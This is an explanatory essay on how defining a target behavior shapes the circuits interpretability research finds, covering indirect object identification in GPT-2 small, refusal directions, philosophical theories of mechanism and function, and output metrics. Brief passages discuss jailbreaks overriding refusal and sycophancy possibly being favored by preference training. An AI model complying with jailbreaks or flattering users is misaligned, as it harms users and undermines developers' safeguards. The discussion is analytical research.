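# How the definition of a target behavior determines which mechanism interpretability finds

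## What has to be fixed before a mechanism can be looked for

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal computations. Most of the work concerns language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A typical study starts from something a model does, such as completing a sentence correctly or declining a request, and ends with a proposal about which internal parts produce it. In between, the researchers have to turn a phrase like "declines a request" into something they can measure. The target behavior is what the mechanism has to explain, as the researcher describes it in words. The task specification is the set of choices that make that behavior measurable.

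Two teams can study a behavior under the same name and find different mechanisms. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) traced refusal in 13 chat models to one direction per model. A direction is roughly an arrow in the space of the model's internal activity. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) call that account incomplete and report distinct directions for different kinds of refusal. One team may have made a mistake, or the two may have asked different questions under one name. A model may also contain several mechanisms that fit one specification equally well, in which case both teams could be right about the same question. To tell these cases apart, a reader has to know what each team fixed before it started looking.

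### From tokens to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher the logit, the more likely that token is to come next. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results, so the probabilities add up to 1. The difference between two tokens' logits therefore equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. A logit difference of 3.56, which will come up again, means that one token is about 35 times as probable as the other, regardless of the other tokens' logits.

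Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token position and updates it through a stack of layers. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Each layer adds to it twice. First come the attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions. Then comes an MLP block, short for multi-layer perceptron, which transforms the vector at each position on its own. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the outcome as a sum:

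residual stream after layer ℓ = input embedding + everything the heads and MLP blocks have added up to layer ℓ

Each token starts as a vector, called the input embedding, and the layers add their contributions to it. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the final position into logits. Transformers are convenient to study in large part because this vector is a sum, so a researcher can alter one contribution, let the rest of the computation run, and see how the output changes.

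### Circuits, ablation, directions and probes

A component's activations are the numbers it outputs on a given prompt. Researchers represent the model as a graph, with attention heads and MLP blocks as nodes and the flow of information between them as connections. A circuit is a subset of that graph that they propose as the mechanism of a behavior.

Researchers usually test such a proposal by ablation, replacing a component's activity with something uninformative to see what depends on it. The replacement can be zero, the component's average over many prompts, or its value on some other prompt. The last option is often called activation patching, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the routine. Researchers run the model on one prompt and save its activations. They then run it on a second, similar prompt, but overwrite a chosen activation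 with the saved one. They check how much the output has changed, then move on to the next component.

Ablating a whole circuit shows whether it is necessary for the behavior, and ablating everything else shows whether it is sufficient. Barez and colleagues note that small circuits rarely pass both tests.

Other studies look for a direction instead of a graph. The activations at one place in the model form a vector, so each prompt corresponds to a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Researchers average the points for prompts that bring out the behavior, then subtract the average for prompts that don't. This gives a vector *r* that points from the second group to the first. Steering adds or subtracts a multiple of *r* from the activations during a run. Ablation scales *r* to length 1 and replaces each activation *x* with *x* − (*x*·*r*)*r*, which removes the part of *x*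 that lies along *r* and leaves the rest.

A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to tell two classes of cases apart, such as true and false statements. An accurate probe is evidence that the activations contain the information, but it does not show that the model uses it, so Barez and colleagues recommend probes mainly as a source of hypotheses for causal tests such as steering.

### Indirect object identification and its 2022 circuit

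The best-studied circuit in a language model performs a very small task called indirect object identification (IOI). In the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) picked this task in *Interpretability in the Wild* because a simple procedure solves it: collect the names in the sentence, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

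They looked for that procedure in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, and proposed a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups. On the example sentence it works roughly like this:

- At the second "John", Duplicate Token Heads look back to the first "John" and record that the name has already occurred, and where.
- Induction Heads arrive at the same signal by a detour. Previous Token Heads have copied information about the first "John" onto the word after it, and the Induction Heads find it there.
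- At the end of the sentence, S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) pick up this signal and steer the next group's attention away from "John".
- Name Mover Heads, now attending mostly to "Mary", copy that name to the output.

The two remaining groups of heads fit the procedure less well. Negative Name Mover Heads push the output away from the name they attend to, which lowers the score of the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads help the model hedge against confident mistakes. Backup Name Mover Heads contribute little to the answer until someone ablates the regular Name Movers, and then they take over the copying. The account covers only attention heads because the team did not intervene on the MLP blocks in any of its experiments.

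GPT-2 small is tiny beside any current model, and few people now care for its own sake how it picks between two names. But *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the task because the answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways, and earlier findings are available for comparison. People also still speak of "the IOI circuit". *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) objects to the phrase because it presupposes that each pair of model and task has one stable circuit to be discovered.

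### The four parts of a task specification

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe a task as a concept that people define but do not specify formally, and that a dataset stands in for. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, define a task more exactly as a distribution of prompts, a rule that determines the right answer to each prompt, and a measure of success. They also add a rule for replacing the ablated activations. In the software toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026), the user similarly specifies prompts, altered prompts and a metric separately from the algorithm that searches for the circuit. With small adjustments, these divisions give four parts: the prompts, the comparison prompts, the output measure and the criterion of success.

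Wang and colleagues built their prompts from 15 sentence templates, which they filled with random single-token names, places and objects. Each sentence mentions two people, the subject's name appears twice, and the subject gives something to the other person. The templates exclude sentences with three people and sentences such as "A drink was given by John to", although both can call for an indirect object. Authors do not always state such limits. The checklist in *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of misaligned behavior in models, has researchers define the target behavior in one to three sentences and then list what the definition excludes, including near misses and lookalikes.

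A comparison prompt is a prompt altered so that the behavior should change, and its activations supply the baseline. For IOI, Wang and colleagues kept the templates but put in three unrelated names. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) gives the example "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". No name occurs twice, so no single name is the right answer, but the grammar is unchanged. To ablate a head, Wang and colleagues replaced its activity with its average over such sentences from the same template. Averaging over the original IOI sentences would have removed too little, because a name occurs twice in every one of them and the average would have kept that information.

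The choice of comparison prompt determines what the circuit can contain. A head that only tracks grammar behaves the same on both kinds of sentence, so ablating it changes nothing and it is left out of the circuit, however much the model depends on it. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) argue in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that the comparison prompt largely defines the task. They point out that if the comparison prompt replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name rather than producing the right name.

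The output measure is the feature of the output that the researcher records. Wang and colleagues used the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", averaged over many sentences. They also recorded the probability of the right name, which averaged 49%. About half of the probability therefore goes to other continuations, most of which the logit difference does not measure. A third option is the KL divergence, which measures how far the probabilities over all next tokens have shifted.

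The last thing to fix is the criterion of success, the standard that a proposed mechanism has to meet. The most common criterion is faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit reproduces the full model on the chosen measure when the rest of the model is ablated. Researchers often take the smallest set of connections that reaches a target level of faithfulness, generally 80% or more according to Rai and colleagues. Wang and colleagues also required completeness, meaning that the circuit still matches the model when the same heads are knocked out of both, and minimality, meaning that every head in the circuit makes a difference.

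Mueller and colleagues separate two aims that the word "faithfulness" covers. One is to find the parts that help the model do the task well. The other is to find every part with a marked effect on the task, including harmful ones. The Negative Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small lower performance on the task, so they belong in the circuit only under the second aim.

### Scoring a circuit

A raw logit difference is hard to judge without knowing what the model scores with nothing left intact. The common formula therefore sets the score against two reference points:

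faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

Here m is the output measure, m(model) its value for the full model, m(circuit) its value when everything outside the circuit is ablated, and m(empty) its value when every component is ablated. A result of 0 means the circuit recovers nothing beyond the empty baseline, and 1 means it matches the full model.

On the IOI sentences, GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of 3.56, and the 2022 circuit falls 0.46 short of that, at 3.10. Wang and colleagues divided 3.10 by 3.56, without subtracting a baseline, and reported 87%. For the normalized version, suppose the model with everything ablated still scores 0.56 (an invented figure). Faithfulness is then (3.10 − 0.56) / (3.56 − 0.56) = 2.54 / 3.00, or about 0.85. If the fully ablated model scored 2.00 instead, the same circuit would get 1.10 / 1.56, or about 0.71. The two results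 differ only because of the baseline, which depends on the comparison prompts and the method of ablation.

The score can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. A circuit without the Negative Name Mover Heads might reach a logit difference of 4.00, above the full model's 3.56. Its faithfulness with the first baseline would then be 3.44 / 3.00, or about 1.15. A score above 1 is not better than a score of 1, because it means the circuit does the task better than the model it has to explain. A circuit that does worse than the empty baseline gets a negative score.

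### The same four parts for refusal

IOI is an easy case because there is one right word and most people would accept the templates as examples of the task. With refusal, each part has several reasonable answers. Arditi and colleagues used only harmful instructions as prompts, while Joad and colleagues also included requests that exceed the model's abilities or lack necessary information. The comparison prompts can be any collection of harmless requests, and the two teams drew theirs from different datasets.

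Output measures for refusal have included stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", a second model's verdict on whether the reply is safe, and the probability of typical refusal words at the very start of the reply. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) uses the last of these. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that stock phrases are less reliable for models that reason at length before they answer. Criteria for success have also differed. Arditi and colleagues wanted a direction whose removal stops refusals and whose addition causes them, with little other change in the model. Joad and colleagues set their steering strength so that the model refused at least 90% of harmful prompts while refusals of harmless ones stayed under a limit. Both teams computed their directions by subtracting one average activation from another, so that step alone cannot explain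 their disagreement.

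## What philosophers mean by the function of a mechanism

The disagreement over refusal resembles an older one about the heart. Galen, a physician of the Roman Empire, believed the heart moved clean blood past waste-carrying blood, which then left through the lungs, so he thought the wall in the middle of the heart was a filter. In the seventeenth century, William Harvey compared the heart to a pump, which made its muscles the important parts. *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism*, a paper in the philosophy of science, uses these two theories to show how an assumption about what an organ does determines which of its features count as working parts. If the heart is a pump, its color and the heat it gives off don't count, because neither helps it pump. Galen was also wrong about the anatomy, since the wall lets no blood through in a healthy adult. The example therefore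 doesn't settle whether two different functions can be equally good starting points, a question philosophers dispute.

### No mechanism without a phenomenon

The "new mechanists" are a loose group of philosophers, among them Carl Craver, William Bechtel and Stuart Glennan, who describe much of biological explanation as the discovery of mechanisms. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, define a mechanism as a collection of entities whose organized activities and interactions are responsible for some phenomenon. Their example is a roundworm that backs up when someone touches its head. Receptors turn the touch into an electrical signal, sensory neurons pass it through other neurons to the motor neurons, and muscles contract. Most of the other things happening inside the worm at the same time have nothing to do with backing up. For Craver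 and colleagues, a mechanism is always a mechanism for some particular thing the worm does, rather than a mechanism of the worm or even of its nervous system.

Researchers therefore describe the phenomenon first, but they can revise that description. They usually start with a rough idea of what a system does, sketch a mechanism, and then use the sketch to describe the phenomenon more exactly. They can revise a task specification in the same way after finding the first circuit.

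### The test of mutual manipulability

If the phenomenon decides which parts belong, researchers need a way to find out which ones those are. Craver proposed a test in 2007 under the name "mutual manipulability". Call the whole system S and the candidate part X. X belongs to the mechanism for something S does if three conditions hold:

1. X is a part of S.
2. In the conditions that matter for the explanation, some change to what X does changes what S does.
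3. In the same conditions, some change to what S does changes what X does.

The test codifies ordinary laboratory practice. *Top-down causation without top-down causes* (Craver and Bechtel, 2007) describes four kinds of experiment. Biologists look for correlations, as when they noticed that cells with more microsomes (small particles in the cell fluid) secreted more, but cells with more mitochondria did not. They remove or slow down a part and look for a deficit in the whole system. They stimulate a part and watch the whole system. Finally, they set the whole system to work and watch the parts, as brain-imaging researchers do when they give a volunteer a task and record where blood flow changes.

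A Name Mover Head in GPT-2 small, one of the attention heads that copy the right name to the output in the IOI task, passes Craver's test. It is part of the model, changing its output changes the logit difference, and replacing an IOI sentence with one that has three different names changes what the head does. The Backup Name Mover Heads do little until someone ablates the regular ones, so whether they pass depends on whether a damaged model is among "the conditions that matter". Failing would not exclude them, because Craver offered the three conditions as sufficient for membership, not necessary.

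Critics including Michael Baumgartner and Lorenzo Casini attacked the third condition. What a whole does consists of what its parts do, so nobody can change the whole first and the parts afterward. The test's idea of an intervention comes from a theory of cause and effect, but a whole and its part are not distinct enough to be cause and effect.

Craver and colleagues accept that the relation between part and whole is not causal, and they revise the test so that intervening on the whole means supplying the input that starts the process, such as the touch on the worm's head. A component belongs to the mechanism if it lies on a causal path between that input and the final output. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, deny that the new version keeps the spirit of the old one without its confusions. *Rethinking interlevel experiments* grants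 that the revision removes the incoherence, but argues that it does so by turning the part-whole relation into ordinary causal mediation.

That is a problem for a philosopher who wants "being a component of" to be a special relation. It matters much less for a language model, because activation patching in a circuit study is already a search for causal mediators, the components that carry the prompt's effect to the logits.

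### Functions as roles

Robert Cummins proposed the standard account of what gives a part its function, the "causal-role" account, in 1975. *Role Functions, Mechanisms, and Hierarchy* (Craver, 2001) quotes his definition in full. In paraphrase, X has the function of doing φ in a system S, relative to an analysis of S's capacity to do ψ, if X can do φ in S and the analysis adequately explains that capacity partly by appeal to X's ability to do φ in S. The heart has the function of pumping relative to an analysis of how the circulatory system delivers oxygen. Likewise, a Duplicate Token Head has the function of detecting repeated names relative to an analysis of how GPT-2 small picks the indirect object.

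Under this definition, a part has a function only relative to an analysis. The heart makes a noise that contributes nothing to circulation but helps a doctor make a diagnosis, so the noise has a function relative to an analysis of diagnosis but not to one of circulation.

Cummins considers such an analysis interesting to the extent that the parts' capacities are simpler than the capacity they explain and different in kind from it, and that the parts have a complex organization. Craver finds this too vague and asks for details of where the parts are, when they act and what they act on. He borrows a contrast from William Wimsatt between a glass of gin and a body. Stirring the gin doesn't change its volume, because any spoonful can take the place of any other, but swapping a heart for a kidney stops circulation. The IOI circuit is like the body in this respect, because the heads that detect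 the repeated name have to act in earlier layers than the heads that use the information.

In this account, the phenomenon does not have to be good for anyone. Craver writes that heart disease, high blood pressure and irregular heartbeat all have mechanisms, and that researchers can analyze them as they would analyze circulation. He later called his position perspectivalism. According to *The Functional Sense of Mechanism* (Garson, 2013), perspectivalism holds that the function of a whole system depends on what researchers want to explain. Once they have chosen, the facts constrain which functions the parts can have. A perspectivalist can therefore say that researchers have misidentified the circuit for a behavior, but not that they chose the wrong behavior to explain.

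### Broken mechanisms and selected effects

Garson thinks that biologists usually mean something stricter. In the disease myasthenia gravis, the immune system attacks the receptors that let nerves activate muscles, and patients can become paralyzed. The receptors play a causal role in the paralysis, so a perspectivalist who wanted to explain it could call them part of a mechanism for paralysis. Garson says that they are a mechanism for muscle contraction and that paralysis results when something stops them from working. In this "functional sense", X is a mechanism for Y only if Y is X's function, and "function" must exclude many of the things X can do. On this view, a disease has no mechanism of its own and results from the breakdown of a mechanism for something else.

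He defends this usage partly on practical grounds. The neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, can fail to close at the head end, causing anencephaly, or lower down, causing spina bifida. A researcher who treats anencephaly as a failure of tube folding, instead of looking for a separate mechanism behind each condition, has to learn how folding normally works and will then naturally ask what happens if it fails somewhere else. An organ can go wrong in many more ways than it can go right, so explaining the few normal functions first takes less work.

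Biologists write about "mechanisms for" diseases, but Garson argues that the phrase is often shorthand. Popular coverage of one study of spreading cancer used such language, but the mechanism was for cell migration, and the cancer had co-opted it. Some tumors also change their proteins in ways that help them resist treatment. Garson accepts this as a mechanism because it has a function for the tumor, though not for the patient.

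Garson's main complaint about causal-role functions is that they are too easy to assign. If aliens wanted to poison humanity through the air, then relative to their interests the function of human lungs would be to put toxic gas into the blood. Toxicologists who develop pesticides have a real interest in killing pests, yet their journals describe poisons as disrupting the pest's normal functions, just as a physiologist would. This is evidence about how toxicologists write, and a perspectivalist can answer that they borrow the physiologist's point of view because it tells them what to disrupt. Garson concedes that one can consistently hold both that mechanisms serve functions and that functions depend on someone's interests. Medical researchers want people to be well, so they would arrive at much the same list of functions either way.

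The most popular account of what makes one function the real one, regardless of anyone's interests, appeals to history. According to selected-effect theories, which Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed, the function of a part is the effect for which selection favored it. Hearts pump, thump and give off heat, but their function is to pump because pumping helped earlier animals survive and reproduce. This account makes sense of malfunction, since a heart that can no longer pump still has pumping as its function. Cummins instead defines a function as a capacity, and Garson doubts that, on this view, a part can keep a function once it has lost the capacity.

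On the selected-effects theory, two physically identical systems can have different functions if their histories differ. This seems to conflict with the mechanists' conviction that how a system's parts work now explains its behavior. A defender can reply that a heart's present structure explains how it moves blood, and that history matters only when someone asks why the heart exists or which of its effects it is supposed to have. Garson would also accept a theory that bases function on current contributions to fitness or, for artifacts, on design.

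### Do levels depend on the observer too?

Many perspectivalists want to treat the mechanism itself as objective. On this view, the researcher chooses the question, but the mechanism's parts and their arrangement into levels do not depend on that choice. *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* argues that the levels cannot be objective if function depends on the researcher's perspective.

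Levels in this debate are levels of part and whole, unlike the layers of a transformer. Craver and Bechtel put X on a lower level than S if X is a component in the mechanism for something S does. They also hold that causation occurs only within a level, because a cause has to be distinct from its effect and a part is not distinct from its whole. The argument is that the choice of function determines which causal interactions count, and things that interact causally are on the same level. Which things are on the same level then determines the rest of the hierarchy, so a different function can produce a different hierarchy, and the two hierarchies may be incompatible.

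The paper's example comes from the brain. When one neuron signals to another across a synapse, the two interact, so they are on the same level. But neurons also influence each other through ephaptic coupling, in which a group of neurons generates an electric field that alters the firing of a single target neuron. The field is made up of the group's activity, so it is one level above the neurons in the group, and it acts on the target, so it must be on the target's level. If the neuron receiving a synaptic signal belongs to the group and the neuron sending it is the target, the same two neurons are on one level for synaptic signaling and on two levels for ephaptic coupling. Ephaptic coupling is a real effect. In a 2019 experiment that the paper cites, slow waves of activity spread through hippocampal tissue that the researchers had cut so that no synapse could carry them.

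Someone who defines functions as selected effects can avoid this problem if evolution favored synaptic signaling and ephaptic coupling is a side effect, because then only the synaptic hierarchy is the real organization of the brain. But the paper mentions evidence that ephaptic coupling helps regulate normal rhythms. If evolution favored both processes, both hierarchies are real and they still cross.

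The perspectivalist can instead give up objective levels and keep nearly everything else, since the argument does not bear on which things exist, which are parts of which, or which affect which. One of the paper's writers accepts this thinner realism, while the other goes back to looking for an objective account of function. The thinner realism would be enough for most interpretability work, since the effect of ablating a given head on a given logit does not depend on anyone's interests.

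### The quarter-neuron problem

Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, raises a problem that remains even if everyone agrees on the function. Her example is a neuron's capacity to release neurotransmitters when exposed to them. The textbook explanation describes receptors, channels, ions and membranes. Her alternative explanation divides the neuron into four chunks, end to end. Exposure changes the state of the first chunk, which changes the second, and so on until the fourth releases the neurotransmitter. This account is true and describes causes acting on organized parts, yet it explains almost nothing.

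Mechanists say that explanations should use real components, not arbitrary pieces, but Franklin-Hall finds no rule in their work for distinguishing them. For example, scientists can detect the properties of a quarter of a neuron with several instruments and manipulate it to affect other things. It exists in healthy cells, and the properties that matter are about as stable as the neuron's own behavior. It also passes the test of mutual manipulability, since interfering with it changes the neuron's output and stimulating the neuron changes its output. Mechanists could say that good parts are whichever ones scientists accept, but then they would only be describing what scientists do.

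The problem is easy to reproduce in a language model. We can divide the 12 layers of GPT-2 small into four blocks of three. Ablating a block will almost certainly alter the logit difference, and changing the prompt will alter what the block does. The four blocks together are the full model, so they are faithful to it, but nobody would accept them as an explanation of how it picks "Mary".

The literature offers two partial answers. Craver describes a component as something with a boundary and a limited number of well-defined points of contact with its surroundings, as the heart has with its veins and arteries. A cut through the middle of a neuron crosses far more connections than that. The other answer appeals to function. *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* points out that a grandfather clock also divides into left and right halves, or into wood and metal, and that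 gears and weights are the natural parts only if we assume that the clock's function is to tell time. This shows why a gear's color is irrelevant, but it may not exclude a quarter of a neuron, which does contribute to the function.

Boundaries help less in a transformer than in a neuron. The three-layer blocks have clean boundaries, since everything enters and leaves them through the residual stream, but each block does too many things at once. An explanation in terms of these blocks violates, or at best barely satisfies, Cummins's rule that the parts should be simpler than the whole.

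### One spinal circuit, two outputs

*Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (Paclet and Duprat, 2026) discusses a computer model of the spinal cord that illustrates the choice of function in a system researchers can take apart completely. The model has 12 neurons and 30 synapses, and it moves an elbow with two opposing muscles. Spindles in the muscles send back signals about length and speed of stretch, and tendon organs send back signals about tension. The team that built the model compared the complete network with four damaged versions, and Paclet and Duprat interpret the results under two definitions of the network's function. The first is to produce smooth, natural arm movements. The second is to produce the "triphasic" pattern of fast movements, in which the muscle that drives the movement fires, the opposing muscle fires to brake it, and the first muscle fires again.

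| Network | Smooth movements | Triphasic pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Full range | Present in fast, large movements |
| No tendon signals | Reduced range, slower | Absent |
| Spindle signals only, no cross-connections between the muscles' circuits | Strongly reduced range | Absent |
| No spindle signals | None | Not applicable |
| No signals from the muscles at all | None | Not applicable |

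Paclet and Duprat conclude that the same system has different minimal structures depending on what the observer takes its function to be. A small circuit with spindle signals is enough if the function is to move the arm smoothly, but the complete network is needed if the function is to produce the triphasic pattern.

The mechanism a researcher identifies here depends on the criterion of success as well as the output. The reduced networks move the arm, but over a smaller range than the complete network. A researcher who required the full range would need the complete network under both definitions, so the contrast between them would disappear.

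The answer is objective even though it depends on the observer's choice. Paclet and Duprat compare degeneracy, in which different structures can produce the same output, to solubility. Salt dissolves in water and not in oil, so it makes no sense to call it soluble without naming a liquid, but whether it dissolves in water is a matter of fact. Likewise, a network's minimal circuit is defined only for a specified behavior, such as smooth movements over a given range. Once that behavior is specified, there is a definite answer, or several.

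Paclet and Duprat add in passing that the question of which output to choose "barely arises" for an artificial network with identified output units. That seems wrong for a language model. Its output units are the logits, but researchers still have to choose whether to measure the difference between two logits, the whole distribution, or a judgment of the finished reply. They say the question arises in full for the spinal cord because movement feeds back into the circuit that caused it. A language model writing a reply is in a similar loop, since each token it produces becomes part of its next input.

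### What training might select

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, apply parts of this debate to neural networks. They argue that interpretability researchers should work with philosophers continually because the field already relies on unexamined philosophical assumptions. One such assumption is that studying mechanisms is an alternative to studying behavior. But if a mechanism is always for some phenomenon, researchers have to study the behavior carefully first, including odd cases and how the behavior breaks down.

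In research on introspection in language models, the phenomenon under study changed while the word "introspection" stayed the same. Early studies measured the accuracy of models' reports about themselves. Philosophers pointed out that a model could be accurate without any access to its own states, because its training data contains a great deal about similar systems. Later experiments therefore tested whether a model predicts its own behavior better than a second model trained on the first model's outputs does.

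Williams and colleagues also reject the idea that each network has one true decomposition. Sparse autoencoders re-describe a model's activations as combinations of simpler features. The number of features they find depends on the experimenter's settings, and one feature at one setting splits into several at another. Williams and colleagues argue that this variation, which many researchers treat as a defect, is one only if there is a uniquely correct set of features to find. They favor explanatory pluralism, which judges a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. This is a further reason to reject the three-layer blocks, which give an engineer almost nothing specific to change.

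Philosophers developed theories of function mostly with organisms in mind, so applying them to a trained network is largely a matter of inference. Under the causal-role account, almost any measurable output has a mechanism. If someone wants to know why GPT-2 small gives a comma a certain probability after an IOI sentence, the components that set that probability have a function relative to that question. But the components must be organized. An output that depended a little on every component, with no particular arrangement among them, would be closer to an aggregate than to the product of a mechanism.

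Under Garson's restriction, far fewer outputs count as having a mechanism. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chat model to answer a request it would normally refuse. A perspectivalist can look for the mechanism of jailbroken compliance, for example. Someone who follows Garson would say that there is only a mechanism for refusal, which the prompt disrupts, and would expect an understanding of that mechanism to explain many different jailbreaks. But developers also train models to follow instructions, so a jailbreak may be one working mechanism overpowering another. That looks more like the tumor that resists treatment than like a failed receptor.

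Applying the restriction requires knowing which functions a network really has, and the obvious place to look is its training. A chat model goes through at least two kinds. Pretraining adjusts the weights so that the model gives more probability to the actual next token in a text. Later preference training rewards whole answers that people prefer, or that a model of people's judgments scores highly.

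Neither pretraining nor preference training is obviously selection in the relevant sense. Natural selection works on competing variants, some of which leave more copies. Gradient descent, the usual training method, keeps a single network and slightly adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. But Garson counts operant conditioning (learning through reward and punishment) as a selection process, and his later theory extends to learning in general and to the pruning of synapses. Pretraining fits that description loosely. Preference training by reinforcement fits it better, because the model produces answers and the kinds that are rewarded become more likely.

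If both stages of training count, a component can have two histories. A direction might first have helped a model predict text about dangerous subjects, and preference training might then have kept it because it triggers refusals. A theory that counts both the effect a part first arose for and the effect it was later kept for would give the direction two functions. A researcher who asks for the function of that direction therefore has to say which stage they mean.

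Selection can also favor behavior the developers never wanted. Suppose raters tended to prefer answers that agreed with them. Components that make the model agree with its user would then be doing what preference training selected them to do, and sycophancy would be their function. If design determines the functions of artifacts, as Garson allows, sycophancy is instead a malfunction.

The accounts also require different evidence. Ablation and patching can establish causal roles in the finished model but not selected effects, because two networks with identical weights would give identical results whatever their histories. To establish selected effects, researchers need the training record, such as copies of the model saved before and after preference training. Even a clear change between the copies might be a by-product of something else that training rewarded.

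GPT-2 small is a simpler case because it was only pretrained, so training could have favored its heads only for improving the prediction of ordinary text. The Negative Name Mover Heads hurt performance on the IOI task, but if they guard against confident mistakes, as their discoverers guessed, they may well still have a selected-effect function. The 2022 study could not have shown this with the logit difference, because the error that pretraining reduces depends on the probability of the correct token, and so on the logits of every token in the vocabulary.

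## Measuring the output: logit difference, full distribution and the model's errors

A component can strongly affect the model's full next-token distribution without affecting the logit difference between two names, so the choice of output measure can determine whether a head is included in the circuit.

### Four measures on one prompt

Write p(t) for the probability that the full model gives to a token t, and q(t) for the probability that the circuit gives it, or the model with some component removed. For a sentence where "Mary" is right and "John" is wrong, the common measures are:

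- logit difference = logit(Mary) − logit(John)
- probability difference = p(Mary) − p(John)
- accuracy = the share of prompts on which the right answer gets the highest score
- KL(model || circuit) = the sum, over every token t in the vocabulary, of p(t) × ln(p(t) / q(t))

Researchers compute logit difference, probability difference and accuracy separately for the model and the circuit. KL divergence compares their output distributions directly and doesn't require a correct answer. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats.

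Probability difference is useful when a prompt has many correct answers. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) describe the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15". The task's measure is the total probability of the endings 18 to 99 minus the total probability of 17 and below.

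An invented example with a three-token vocabulary shows how far the measures can diverge. The full model gives "Mary" a logit of 6, "John" 3 and "the" 4. Component A adds 3 to the logits of both names, while component B adds 3 only to that of "Mary".

| | Full model | Without A | Without B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits (Mary, John, the) | 6, 3, 4 | 3, 0, 4 | 3, 3, 4 |
| Probabilities (Mary, John, the) | 84%, 4%, 11% | 27%, 1%, 72% | 21%, 21%, 58% |
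| Logit difference | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Probability difference | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Most likely token | Mary | the | the |
| KL from the full model (nats) | 0 | 0.81 | 0.91 |

For component A, the KL divergence is 0.814, the sum of the terms for "Mary" (0.976), "John" (0.049) and "the" (−0.211).

Removing A leaves the logit difference at exactly 3, because the logits of both names fall by the same amount. But without A the model would no longer predict a name at all, so A scores almost as high as B on KL divergence. The logit difference measures only the model's preference for Mary over John, which A doesn't affect, while the KL divergence measures the change in the whole output distribution. A therefore belongs in an explanation of why GPT-2 small gives "Mary" a probability of 84%, but not in an explanation of how it tells the giver from the recipient.

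Accuracy depends on which answers are compared. The model without A still ranks the correct name above the other name, but it ranks some other token above both, so it is right only if the comparison is limited to the two names.

Each measure also has limits that the example doesn't show. The logit difference can rise because the right answer's logit rose or because the wrong answer's fell, and the difference alone isn't enough to tell which happened. It covers only the tokens that the researcher picked, just as a word-based score for refusal covers only the words on its list. This problem is worse for longer answers. *Beyond Patching* (2026) scores country names that span several tokens by their first token alone, as the original releases of those tasks did.

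As Heimersheim and Nanda point out, a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. A component's score on this metric therefore depends on what the rest of the model is doing. Accuracy is an even cruder metric. If ten heads each raise the right answer's logit a little, removing any one of them may leave accuracy unchanged, making all ten look unimportant.

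The KL divergence is never negative, so it cannot show whether a circuit does the task better or worse than the model. It also compares only outputs. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) discusses pairs of models that have an arbitrarily small KL divergence, even though no invertible linear map can bring their internal representations close together. A small divergence guarantees similar representations only under an extra boundedness assumption. These pairs are separate models, whereas a circuit shares its weights with the model it is supposed to explain, so this is more a caution about KL than a direct objection to using it on circuits.

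### The 2023 case for KL and the 2024 case for the logit difference

Conmy and colleagues built an algorithm called ACDC, for Automatic Circuit DisCovery, to take over the slowest part of a circuit study. ACDC starts from the model's full graph and works back from the output. At each connection, it swaps in the value from the comparison prompt and recomputes the KL divergence. It deletes the connection for good if

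KL(model || circuit without the connection) − KL(model || circuit) < τ

where τ is a threshold that the researcher sets. A high threshold gives a small circuit and a low one gives a large circuit.

Earlier work on IOI had used the logit difference. Conmy and colleagues tried it with ACDC in several ways and disliked all of them. When the algorithm simply maximized the logit difference, some small circuits reached values above 15, compared with about 4 for the full model, which made them poor descriptions of the model.

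Matching the model's logit difference instead of maximizing it was unstable. During one run of an early version, the circuit's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, crossing the model's value. Whenever the circuit was above the target, the algorithm removed parts that it would have kept had the circuit been below, so the result depended on the order in which it visited them. Another variant ignored the target and deleted any connection whose removal barely changed the logit difference in either direction. On IOI, this did even worse than maximizing.

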